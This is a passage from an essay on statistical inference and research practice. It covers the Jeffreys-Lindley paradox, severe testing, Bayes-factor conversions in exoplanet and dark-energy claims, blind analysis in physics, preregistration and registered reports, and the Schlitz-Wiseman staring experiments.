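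If z stays the same, this grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 bits, a 3.6-sigma result would favour a real departure from 50% by about 9 to 1. With a million bits the evidence would be roughly even, and with 10 billion it would favour chance by more than 100 to 1. As the sample grows, the same number of sigma corresponds to a hit rate closer to 50%. If all rates were equally likely, the probability of a hit rate within 0.05 percentage points of 50% would be only 1 in 1,000.

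The disagreement also depends on the prior giving extra probability to a hit rate of exactly 50%. A Bayesian who spread the prior probability evenly over all hit rates would be more than 99.98% sure that the true rate is above 50%, which agrees with the one-sided p-value. Chance comes out ahead only when the prior puts a substantial share of the probability on exactly 50%.

### How a narrower prior reverses the result

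York Dobyns, who worked at the laboratory, defended its frequentist analysis. In *On the Bayesian Analysis of REG Data* (1992), he argued that an alternative hypothesis should concentrate its prior probability on tiny effects, much as Bem and colleagues later argued about precognition.

Suppose the alternative allows only hit rates from 49.95% to 50.05%. This range is a thousandth as wide as the original, so each rate inside it gets a thousand times as much prior weight. The observed rate lies well inside, so the Bayes factor in favour of chance falls from 12 to 0.012, which is about 84 to 1 against chance. Other ranges give other answers:

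| Hit rates allowed by the alternative | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 12 in favour of chance |
| 45.8% to 54.2% | About even |
| 49.95% to 50.05% | 84 against chance |
| 50% to 50.024% | 316 against chance |
| Exactly the observed rate | 685 against chance |

Dobyns was right that the first alternative describes psi poorly, but the last two fit the data so well because their limits come from the data. A believer who had named a narrow range before the experiment could fairly claim about 84 to 1.

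Dobyns also compared error rates for a device that produces 150 million bits. If its true hit rate were 50.02%, a frequentist testing at the 0.01 level would miss the effect 1% of the time. A Bayesian who used the widest prior, and accepted whichever hypothesis the Bayes factor favoured, would miss it 27% of the time. But the Bayesian would wrongly reject chance only about once in 50,000 experiments, compared with once in 100 for the frequentist. The comparison is a good argument against using a very wide prior to look for a tiny effect, but not against Bayesian methods in general, because a narrower prior would miss the effect less often.

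*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* reports that statisticians still disagree about how to resolve the paradox and how much it matters for science. For the generator, at least, it is fairly clear that anyone who reports "12 to 1 in favour of chance" should also report which alternative hypothesis chance was compared with.

### Guarantees and severe tests

Frequentists can guarantee a test's false positive rate whatever anyone believed beforehand, provided that the model is right and the researcher follows the plan.

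Mayo (1996), in *Why Pearson Rejected the Neyman-Pearson (Behavioristic) Philosophy*, argues that scientists want more from statistical tests than a low rate of mistakes over a lifetime of testing. They can also use error rates to judge how well a particular experiment has probed a particular claim. Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if it would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false.

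In the generator data, if the true hit rate were only 50%, a score lower than the observed one would have occurred more than 99.98% of the time, so the claim that the rate exceeds 50% passes a severe test. The corresponding figure is 94% for the claim that the rate exceeds 50.01%, but only 32% for 50.02%, so the data give no good grounds for claiming an effect that large. This is a useful answer to the problem of huge samples because it shows how small an effect the data support, not just that the result is significant.

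Mayo also separates a statistical hypothesis from the scientific claim it is supposed to support. A severe test of whether people changed the hit rate by thought would also have to be good at revealing other causes of the surplus of hits.

Frequentists can support a null hypothesis too, if they say how large an effect would matter. *Why Psychologists Should Not Change The Way They Analyze Their Data* gives the example of a weight-loss drug. No trial can show that the drug has exactly no effect, but a large enough trial can show that it almost certainly takes off less than a pound a month. The Transparent Psi Project used this approach in its frequentist test, which required the whole confidence interval to lie below 51%.

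### Steinhardt's horse races

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt goes further in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* and argues that frequentist guarantees can hold without a correct model of the data. His main example is a gambler who hears many people's advice before each horse race.

The gambler starts by giving every adviser equal weight, reduces an adviser's weight after each bad tip, and bets according to the weighted advice. Suppose the loss on each race lies between 0 and 1. With N advisers and T races, a standard version of this method keeps the gambler's total expected loss within

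$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln N}$$

of the best adviser's. With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, that is 322, or about 0.03 per race. The guarantee holds even if the results are correlated or somebody rigs the races. A Bayesian can prove that no other method does better on average, but only if the prior correctly describes how the data arose, which Steinhardt thinks is very rarely true.

This guarantee is impressive, but it compares the gambler only with the advisers. If all billion of them are bad, the gambler will lose money too. Steinhardt also notes that for one common way of scoring predictions, the method is ordinary Bayesian updating. Yudkowsky replied that he regards Bayesianism as the background theory that should explain why any successful algorithm works, including a frequentist one, and that it was never meant to be a toolbox of algorithms.

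Steinhardt concedes that much bad science uses frequentist statistics, but adds that nearly all science does. He doubts that Bayesian methods would help much with multiple testing. A Bayesian can correct for testing a hundred hypotheses by spreading the prior probability over them, but researchers often don't write those hypotheses down, or discard them before anyone else sees them.

### Selective reporting

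In *Posterior-Hacking*, Simonsohn (2014) tested whether Bayesian calculations would catch this. He reanalysed the experiment that he, Simmons and Nelson had used to obtain the absurd result that a Beatles song made students younger. A Bayesian 95% interval supported this result as strongly as the frequentist interval did.

He then simulated experiments with no effect and counted how often a researcher could reach either a p-value below 0.01 or a Bayes factor above 3. With the default prior he used, these are similarly strict. The researcher could collect more data, choose among three outcomes, drop a condition and drop outliers:

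| Choices open to the researcher | p-value below 0.01 | Bayes factor above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more people per group if necessary | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Any of the four choices | 20.1% | 20.8% |

This is consistent with the mathematical limit on how often a Bayes factor can mislead when someone stops early. That limit covers only one planned comparison with all the data included, so it doesn't apply when someone picks the best of several comparisons.

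Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, explains the mistake in Bayesian terms. If people see a result only when it falls in some range C, the correct likelihood has to include that condition:

$$P(\text{data}\mid\text{hypothesis, reported})=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{hypothesis})}{P(C\mid\text{hypothesis})}$$

Suppose an experimenter tests one person after another and reports only the first to score 60 or more out of 100. The score is exactly 60. Taken at face value, it favours a 55% hit rate over chance by 4.5 to 1. But people with a 55% hit rate reach 60 about 18.3% of the time, and people guessing by chance reach it 2.84% of the time. The corrected Bayes factor is

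$$4.5\times\frac{0.0284}{0.183}=0.70$$

so the report is slight evidence in favour of chance. The correction works only if the reader knows about the selection. Simonsohn quotes a textbook by Gelman and colleagues on this point, which holds that a full definition of the data "should include information on how the observed values arose".

Giordano traces the idea that Bayesians are immune to such problems partly to Edwards, Lindman and Savage. They discussed stopping rules that are sure to be met, for which the correction makes no difference. Their example of a rule that might not be met was a joke about a naturalist who reports no lions drinking at a waterhole because lions chased him away first. They said they could not think of a serious example, but selective reporting is one.

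### Gelman's compromise

Gelman uses priors but doesn't treat the posterior as the end of the analysis. In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), he discusses using frequentist methods to judge Bayesian ones. He also prefers to compare methods by their specific virtues instead of calling one school subjective and the other objective.

One of his main tools is simulating new data from a fitted model to see whether they resemble the real data. Suppose 20 of the coin guesser's 60 hits came in a row. The p-value and the Bayes factor would not change, because both calculations use only the total number of hits. To check the model, a Bayesian would draw many hit rates from the posterior, simulate 100 guesses with each, and record the longest run of hits. Well under 1% of the simulations would contain a run of 20. The assumption of a constant hit rate would look wrong, and the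 experimenter might discover that the guesser could see the coin for part of the session.

This is close to a significance test and shares its advantage of not needing a specific alternative. Sellke and colleagues, who generally prefer Bayes factors, also recommend calibrated p-values for this purpose. The check still depends on choosing a feature that would reveal the problem, and a test of the total number of hits would have found nothing wrong.

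### Default priors and borrowed thresholds

Bayesian methods expose assumptions only if researchers choose those assumptions deliberately. In psychology, many researchers use a default prior and compare the result with a standard threshold. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor* objects to both habits.

The paper looked for priors that, in an experiment with 100 people, would make the Bayes factor as likely to favour the null hypothesis when the null is true as to favour the alternative when the alternative is true. The prior's width, measured by its scale parameter, had to be 0.125 for a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and 0.90 for an effect of 0.4. A researcher who accepts a default width of 1 therefore favours the null hypothesis when effects are small, perhaps without knowing it.

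Thresholds can matter as much. *Why Psychologists Should Not Change The Way They Analyze Their Data* applied different thresholds to the ten Bayes factors that Wagenmakers and colleagues had calculated for Bem's experiments. Raising the original threshold from 3 to 10 would have made all ten tests inconclusive, not just six. If any Bayes factor above or below 1 counted as evidence, six would have favoured chance and four psi.

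Until recently, psychologists published little work that used Bayes factors. *Bayes factors do not solve the credibility problem in psychology* (2016) searched *Psychological Science* from 1990 to 2015 and found only six articles containing the term. The low number of known abuses in those years is therefore poor evidence that the method prevents abuse. Astronomers have used Bayes factors more, and a survey of their work found a common mistake.

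### Turning Bayes factors into sigmas

Astronomers study the atmosphere of a planet outside the solar system by measuring which wavelengths of starlight it absorbs. To look for a molecule, they fit models with and without that molecule to the spectrum and calculate a Bayes factor. Many then convert the Bayes factor into sigmas, which are more familiar to their readers.

The usual conversion from Bayes factors to sigmas inverts the calibration bound of Sellke and colleagues. It became popular through a table in *How to Distinguish between Cloudy Mini-Neptunes and Water/Volatile-Dominated Super-Earths* (2013), by Björn Benneke and Sara Seager, in which a Bayes factor of 21 corresponds to 3.0 sigma. Benneke later warned against the practice in a paper with Kipping. *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances* (2025) points out that Sellke and colleagues had wanted to show how weak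 ordinary p-values are. Astronomers were using the same formula to make modest Bayes factors sound impressive.

Their main example is a 2025 claim that the planet K2-18 b has dimethyl sulphide or a related molecule in its atmosphere. On Earth, living things produce most dimethyl sulphide, so the claim attracted a lot of attention. The Bayes factors ranged from 17.5 to 68, and the lowest converts to 2.9 sigma. The paper reported evidence at 3 sigma, and the university's press release gave a 0.3% probability that the observations had occurred by chance. But even if the models with and without the molecules were equally probable beforehand, a Bayes factor of 17.5 would leave a 5.4% probability for the model without them. If the molecules had a prior probability of 1%, the same Bayes factor would raise it to only 15%.

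Kipping and Benneke compare five ways to convert a Bayes factor. Applied to 17.5, they give quite different answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Calibration bound, used backwards | 2.9 sigma |
| √(2 ln B), where B is the Bayes factor | 2.4 sigma |
| Treat 1/(B + 1) as a two-sided p-value | 1.9 sigma |
| Calibration bound, minus one sigma | 1.9 sigma |
| Treat 2/(B + 1) as a two-sided p-value | 1.6 sigma |

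They recommend reporting only the Bayes factor. This is good advice, but one of their reasons is wrong. They say that the backwards formula gives the highest possible sigma, and that the 2013 paper should have written "at most" 3.0 sigma instead of "at least". Under the bound, a 3-sigma result can't have a Bayes factor above 21, so data with a Bayes factor of 21 must be at least 3 sigma, and the paper's original wording was correct. The frequentist significance of the same data will usually be higher than the figure converted from the Bayes factor.

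The conversion misleads for a different reason, which Kipping and Benneke also give. Many readers treat sigmas as a measure of confidence. A Bayes factor of 3 becomes about 2 sigma, which they may take to mean a 5% chance of error. But if the two hypotheses started at even odds, the null hypothesis still has a probability of 25%. The conversion therefore brings the familiar misreading of the p-value into an analysis that had avoided it.

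Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, surveyed the literature on exoplanet atmospheres and found that the conversion was widely used. In one of their examples, it gives 3.67 sigma, equivalent to a p-value of about 0.00024, but the probability of the null model is 0.0044, 18 times as high. A later paper, *Atmospheric retrieval evidence for water isotopologue HDO on exoplanet WASP-39b* (2026), which searches for a heavy form of water, acknowledges that the conversion does not work but still prints the converted values in parentheses beside the Bayes factors.

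### Is dark energy changing?

Cosmologists have a disagreement that is harder to resolve, because both calculations can be correct. Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. In the standard model, its density is constant. The DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, compared that model with one in which two extra parameters let dark energy change over time.

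*A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) set DESI's frequentist results beside Bayesian ones. The table converts its logarithms into ordinary Bayes factors. CMB stands for the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, and the other additions are catalogues of exploding stars:

| Data | Frequentist preference for change | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
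| DESI alone | 1.7 sigma | 4.3 for constant dark energy |
| DESI and CMB | 3.1 sigma | 1.8 for constant |
| DESI and Pantheon+ supernovae | 1.7 sigma | 16 for constant |
| DESI and Union3 supernovae | 2.7 sigma | 1.3 for change |
| DESI and Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 3.3 sigma | 4.8 for change |
| The same, with supernovae recalibrated | Not given | 5.1 for constant |

The fifth row also shows that the exoplanet formula understates the frequentist significance. It converts a Bayes factor of 4.8 to 2.3 sigma, but the frequentist value is 3.3 sigma.

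For DESI and the CMB, the best-fitting version of changing dark energy makes the data about 520 times as probable as constant dark energy does. The frequentist test starts from this best fit and allows for the two extra quantities, which gives 3.1 sigma. The Bayesian calculation averages over every combination of values that the prior allows, and most of them fit badly. Averaging reduces the ratio of 520 by a factor of about 900, so the Bayesian result slightly favors constant dark energy.

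*The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026) calls this dependence on the prior a useful safeguard. It correctly argues that the frequentist analysis doesn't directly measure the evidence for changing dark energy, but the safeguard is only as reliable as the prior. If the priors are flat, halving the range of both extra quantities, while keeping the values that fit well, would multiply the Bayes factor by about four, to a little over 2 to 1 in favour of change. The calibration bound suggests that a prior spread around constant dark energy could give a Bayes factor of at most about 30 to 1.

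A Bayes factor of 1.8 for constant dark energy is nearly neutral, so it doesn't refute dynamical dark energy. But 3.1 sigma is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Some of the apparent conflict also comes from asking different questions. *Bayesian and frequentist perspectives agree on dynamical dark energy* (2025) claims agreement in its title. *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* accepts that the two approaches check each other well when physicists estimate quantities. The inconsistency arises when physicists compare models.

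The last two rows of the table may matter more than the choice of framework. Recalibrating the supernovae changed the Bayes factor about 24-fold, from moderate evidence for change to moderate evidence against it. Nobody could have predicted the shift in calibration from either the 3.3 sigma or the Bayes factor of 4.8.

### What neither calculation can see

Each framework can expose a mistake that the other can hide. Frequentist error rates show when a procedure will often produce false positives, even if every analysis looks convincing by itself. A Bayes factor shows when a significant result may fit the alternative hypothesis no better than it fits the null hypothesis, and the prior shows when a claim needs an implausibly large effect. But researchers still have to describe the procedure honestly when they calculate error rates, and choose a sensible alternative when they use Bayesian methods.

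The generator experiment shows how little we can learn about anything else from the totals. Dobyns gave a good argument against a simple fault in the machine. People aimed for ones and zeros almost equally often, so a constant bias towards ones would nearly cancel out. From the laboratory's calibration tests, he calculated that such a bias could shift the hit rate by no more than 0.00011 percentage points. The observed surplus was about 160 times as large.

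A Bayesian analysis of the totals would not reveal missing data. The laboratory grouped the bits into 522,450 trials of 200. If people had no influence at all, leaving out about 800 of the lowest-scoring trials, or one in 650, would produce the whole surplus. This example is hypothetical and isn't meant to suggest that the laboratory left out any trials. But someone who had only the totals would calculate the same p-value of 0.0003 and the same Bayes factors whether or not it had.

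Someone with the records of individual trials could find out whether any were missing. About 600 trials should have fewer than 79 hits by chance, and in this example there would be none. A frequentist could test for that gap, and a Bayesian could add missing trials as a third hypothesis, but both would first have to think of the possibility and get the records.

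## Which research procedures catch errors that neither framework catches?

Finding missing trials in old records takes investigation, which starts only if somebody suspects a problem. Researchers can also organize their work so that some errors are difficult to make. For example, they can keep people from knowing which result to expect, as Chadwick did with the observers in Vienna.

### Hiding the answer

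Physicists can bias a result even when machines do the counting, as *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes. A physicist whose result disagrees with the accepted value looks for a bug and probably finds one. The physicist keeps fixing bugs until the result agrees, then stops looking. Every correction may be right, but errors that push the result towards the accepted value are less likely to be found.

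Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, gives a possible example. Measurements of the ratio of two B-meson lifetimes agreed so closely that chi-squared was 4.5, when about 13 would be normal. Chance would produce agreement that close only 1.5% of the time. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) is more sceptical about this kind of bias, noting that the most dramatic historical shifts in measured values came with large gains in accuracy, which suggests that physicists had switched techniques.

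In a blind analysis, physicists settle every step before they see the result. F. G. Dunnington did this in 1933 when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector, so he asked his machinist to pick an angle near 340°. Dunnington measured the angle accurately only when he was ready to publish.

Software now does the machinist's job. The KTeV experiment, which measured a tiny asymmetry in the decay of particles called kaons, displayed

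$$\text{hidden value}=\pm1\times\text{fitted value}+C$$

where a computer chose the sign and the constant C at random and kept both secret. Suppose the fitted value is 0.0020, the sign is negative and C is 0.0050. The screen shows 0.0030. If a different data selection raises the fitted value to 0.0022, the screen shows 0.0028. The physicists can see that the selection changes the result by 0.0002, but not whether it brings the result closer to what they expect. KTeV revealed the real value to itself only a week before announcing it.

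For rare events, physicists hide part of the data instead. One team searched for a kaon decay that the Standard Model did not predict, in an experiment sensitive to one such decay in 10¹¹. The team fixed its selection rules and estimated the background before looking at any events in the region where the decay would appear. This works only if physicists know where to look. A new particle of unknown mass could appear anywhere, and Roodman thinks searches for one may be the most vulnerable to bias.

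### The muon's secret clock

The muon, a heavy relative of the electron, wobbles in a magnetic field. From the frequency of the wobble, physicists calculate the muon's anomalous magnetic moment, which the Standard Model predicts. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had found a value a little over two parts per million above the prediction. The physicists who repeated the measurement at Fermilab all knew both numbers.

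According to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?*, two scientists from outside the collaboration set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency in March 2018. If the clock runs 10 parts per million fast, the muons' wobble appears 10 parts per million too slow, an error several times the disputed difference. *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2* describes a second layer of blinding, in which each analyst also had a private software offset so that the analysis groups could not adjust their work to match each other's answers.

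Magnetics Magazine's *Game Changer* reports that the team opened the envelope containing the clock frequency during a teleconference on 25 February 2021. A commentary in APS Physics, by someone who had gone through a similar process at Brookhaven, called this moment exciting and "somewhat terrifying", because nobody may revise the answer afterwards. The team's result confirmed Brookhaven's.

For the final data, Zeng (2025) lists five analysis groups using 20 methods, again with hidden offsets. Fermilab News' *Muon g-2 announces most precise measurement of the magnetic anomaly* (2025) reports that the result agreed with the earlier runs, but the result no longer conflicts with the Standard Model. Charity (2025), in *Highlights from muon g − 2*, compares it with a newer prediction that uses a different method for the hardest part of the calculation. The prediction had changed while the measurement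 held steady, and blinding the experiment could protect only the measurement.

Blinding has other limits. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that it relies on people's good faith not to look, and that an analysis is no longer fully blind if anyone changes a step after the results are revealed. A team that finds an obvious mistake at that point must therefore either publish it or stop claiming that the analysis was fully blind. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* argues that hiding data can also severely hinder the search for systematic errors and conceal unexpected events.

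Blinding does not correct faults in the apparatus. The OPERA physicists analysed their neutrino data blind, using outdated timing corrections that made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 1,050 nanoseconds early. This hid the actual result until they put in the correct values, but that result was still wrong because an optical fibre was badly connected.

### Registering heart trials

Preregistration limits flexible analysis by fixing researchers' choices in advance. In clinical trials, the most important choice is the primary outcome, which they will use to judge the treatment.

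Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. None of the 30 was registered before publication. All 25 later trials were, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

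The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, the success rate could have been close to the old one.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether later trials had set a harder test by comparing new drugs with effective old ones. They had not, since about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. Another possibility is that early trials measured things that are easier to change than survival, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. A rough count from the published list of trials shows that this can't explain the drop:

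| Primary outcome | Benefit before 2000 | Benefit from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Blood pressure, artery width and other indirect measures | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

Other explanations are harder to exclude. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Several of the early successes were real, and doctors still prescribe blood pressure drugs, as well as beta-blockers after heart attacks. If researchers tested the best ideas first, later ideas would have failed more often under any rules.

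The dates also make it hard to attribute the decline to registration, and Kaplan and Irvin rightly do not claim that registration caused it. The public registry opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had started before then. Their researchers may have registered before seeing the results, but not before starting the trial. For comparison, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%.

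A result can be sound even if it was not the study's original target. The aspirin trial of American doctors was designed to test whether aspirin reduced cardiovascular deaths, and it found no reduction. But the difference in heart attacks was far too large to be explained by having several outcomes to choose from.

### Accepting papers before the results exist

In a registered report, the journal reviews the question and the methods before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish whatever they find. Ordinary preregistration includes no such promise, so a journal can still reject a dull result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

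The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, and researchers may prefer to repeat findings they doubt. Others may choose the format for risky ideas because they know they can publish a negative result.

Such differences can explain a low rate in registered reports more easily than a 96% rate in ordinary papers. If about 46% of the hypotheses were true, and tests had 90% power and a 5% false positive rate, 44% of tests would be significant. A 96% rate without any selection is even harder to believe than the 90% rate that Tyner and colleagues found across the social and behavioural sciences. Scheel and colleagues consider less publication bias and fewer false positives in registered reports a plausible explanation for the gap.

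### How often do researchers follow the plan?

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis of 92 preregistered studies, only 15 of which followed their plans completely. Sandoval-Lentisco et al. (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, found that preregistration was uncommon in that field and that most departures from the plans were undisclosed. Partly because of such evidence, *Psychological Science* stopped giving badges to preregistered papers, though its editors said they still valued preregistration. The journal had awarded 296 of these badges by the end of 2022, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan*.

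Some departures from a preregistered plan improve a study. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) discusses cases such as data that violate an assumption of the planned test. It suggests asking how the change affects the test's severity, Mayo's term for how likely the test was to expose a false claim. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper’s Philosophy*, replies that preregistration does not make severity easier to judge once departures are allowed. The worry is reasonable because a change prompted by the data brings back Gelman and Loken's problem of forking paths.

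A public plan still lets critics check whether a paper reports the planned analysis. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, discusses a psychology paper about pledges whose abstract called the study "pre-registered". A plan existed, but the evidence in the paper came from a different analysis. Readers could discover this by comparing the two documents, but the plan did not prevent the journal from publishing the paper.

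### A believer and a sceptic

Opponents have a strong motive to check each other's work, which makes them useful collaborators. Marilyn Schlitz, who believes in psi, and Richard Wiseman, who doesn't, had each tested whether people can sense an unseen stare, and only Schlitz had found an effect. *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* (Wiseman and Schlitz, 2005; first published in 1997) reports the experiment they then ran together.

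In October 1995, 32 people came to Wiseman's laboratory at the University of Hertfordshire in England. Each sat in front of a video camera while electrodes recorded the skin's electrical activity, which changes with arousal. In a room about 20 metres away, the experimenter stared at the person's image on a monitor during half of the 32 half-minute trials and looked away during the rest. The trials ran in blocks of four, ordered at random as either "stare, away, away, stare" or "away, stare, stare, away", so that a steady drift in the readings would affect both conditions equally.

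Wiseman tested 16 people and Schlitz tested the other 16, using the same rooms, equipment and procedure. Schlitz's participants reacted differently when she stared (p = 0.04), but Wiseman's did not when he stared (p = 0.64). They then repeated the experiment at Schlitz's laboratory in California with 35 people each. The p-values were 0.05 for Schlitz and 0.69 for Wiseman.

A third experiment, which Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues (2006), in *Of two minds*, published, tried to find out what Schlitz was doing differently. One experimenter greeted the participant and either the same person or the other did the staring. An assistant assigned 100 people at random to the four combinations. The Parapsychological Association's *Proceedings of Presented Papers* (2005) gives the average scores, where zero means no reaction to staring and each figure has a standard error of about 0.2:

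| | Schlitz stared | Wiseman stared |
|---|---|---|
| Schlitz greeted | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Wiseman greeted | −0.09 | −0.03 |

There was no sign of an effect in any combination, even when Schlitz did both jobs.

### What could explain the difference?

The two experimenters' results in each of the first two experiments may differ less than they seem to. One result can be significant and the other non-significant without the difference between them being significant. In the first experiment, a direct comparison of Schlitz's and Wiseman's participants gave a p-value of 0.17. For the second, the published effect sizes suggest a p-value of about 0.3 if both effects went in the same direction, or 0.1 if they went in opposite directions.

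The direction of Schlitz's own effect is also unclear. The 2005 proceedings say that her earlier participants were more active during staring, but the discussion section implies the opposite. Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research* says it is uncertain whether her second result matched her first. Some of the confusion may come from the equipment, since the first experiment measured skin resistance, which falls with arousal, and the third measured conductance, which rises with it. If her first two effects went in opposite directions, the second experiment did not replicate the first.

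Schlitz and Wiseman treated participants differently. *Stillschweigendes Wissen in der Remote Staring-Forschung* (Watt, Wiseman and Schlitz, 2005) reports interviews in which Schlitz said that she built rapport, told participants that earlier research suggested the effect was real, and moved her hands and said their names while staring. Wiseman gave a brief, factual introduction and found the staring extremely boring. A warm welcome might make participants more alert throughout the session, but it can't by itself make them react at the right moments, because they did not know when the experimenter was staring. Reacting at those moments would take psi or some ordinary signal reaching them.

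Wiseman and Schlitz thought an ordinary signal was unlikely in the first experiment, because the rooms were far apart and a flaw in the shared procedure should have affected both sets of results. Fraud was still possible, but both experimenters knew the full list of participants and each copied all the data every day, so a cheat would have had to replace the readings before the other experimenter copied them. Schlitz did not obviously get more gifted participants, although people in the first experiment mostly went to whichever experimenter was free instead of being assigned at random.

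Believers can say that Schlitz was better at bringing out psi, or that both experimenters unconsciously used psi to get the results they wanted. A sceptical article from the Center for Inquiry (2000) answers that such an influence would be at least as mysterious as the staring effect. Psi Encyclopedia suggests that Wiseman's negative psi could have cancelled Schlitz's positive psi in the third experiment. But the 25 people in the first cell of the table still averaged close to zero, although Wiseman neither greeted nor stared at them. His presence in the building would have had to be enough to cancel the effect, though it apparently had not been enough before.

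Chance could have produced Schlitz's first two results, though two p-values of 0.05 or less in a row would occur by chance only once in 400 attempts. An unnoticed flaw could also have produced them, since the third experiment had better equipment than the first two and much better protection against sensory cues than the second. Schlitz did the staring in 50 sessions of the third experiment, and their average score was −0.04, with a standard error of 0.14. This average is about 2.6 standard errors below her effect size of 0.33 in the second experiment, if the two measures are roughly comparable. The evidence does not establish a staring effect, or even a reliable difference between the experimenters.

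Schlitz and colleagues left the question open and predicted that sceptics and believers would each prefer their own explanation. Working together had ruled out some of the usual excuses, such as different equipment, but they had not agreed beforehand on what would count as a failure, as the panel for the Transparent Psi Project did. *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster Constructive Replication* proposes another safeguard, in which opponents settle the analysis using data altered to hide the result, so that neither side can choose a method because it gives the answer they prefer.

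### Many teams, one dataset

Even analysts with no stake in the answer can disagree. In a 2018 project, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, and 20 teams found a significant effect.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) extended this approach to 100 published studies, with at least five analysts for each. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft reports a total of 457 analysts and 504 reanalyses. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 43% differed from it by more than 0.20. The average effect that Bem reported for precognition was only slightly larger than 0.20.

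Sampling error can't explain these differences, because everyone who reanalysed a study used the same data. A confidence interval from a single analysis therefore doesn't include them. Suppose the sampling error of an estimate is 0.10 and reasonable analyses of the data vary with a standard deviation of 0.20. The combined uncertainty is √(0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.22, more than twice the 0.10 that a single analysis would report. Some reanalyses are better than others, though, so the project also asked other experts to judge whether the methods were appropriate.

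The same bad data can mislead many teams. If Soal had sent his altered lists to a hundred statisticians, they would all have found a large surplus of hits. Betty Markwick found the problem by examining the lists themselves, which is the main argument for open data. Publishing every trial lets outsiders look for repeated sequences, missing low scores or an unusual exclusion. Publishing does not help with sessions that nobody recorded, and a researcher can upload invented data as easily as real data. The Transparent Psi Project reduced the risk of unrecorded sessions by uploading data live.

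### Weak theories and unplanned discoveries

None of these procedures produces a theory worth testing. Preregistering a prediction that one group will score higher than another does not answer Meehl's objection that such predictions are too easy to get right. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, points to long-standing calls for better theories and for experiments that test rival explanations against each other. Researchers can preregister such experiments once they have designed them.

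Poor measurement survives preregistration too. Random errors in two measures shrink the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}$$

where reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. If the true correlation is 0.30 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the expected correlation is only 0.15. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 350 people instead of 85. If a questionnaire measures the wrong thing altogether, even 350,000 people won't help.

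Strict plans could also discourage researchers from exploring. Geiger and Marsden saw alpha particles turn through large angles before Rutherford had a theory that predicted it, and no registered hypothesis would have covered the atomic nucleus. Preregistration allows such discoveries but separates them from planned tests. This is useful because unplanned findings can disappear on further testing, as the below-chance scores in the later online versions of Bem's experiment did.

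When collecting new data is too expensive, researchers can explore one part of the data and test what they find on the rest. Physicists sometimes tune an analysis on a small sample of events, which they must then leave out of the final result if they want to call it blind.
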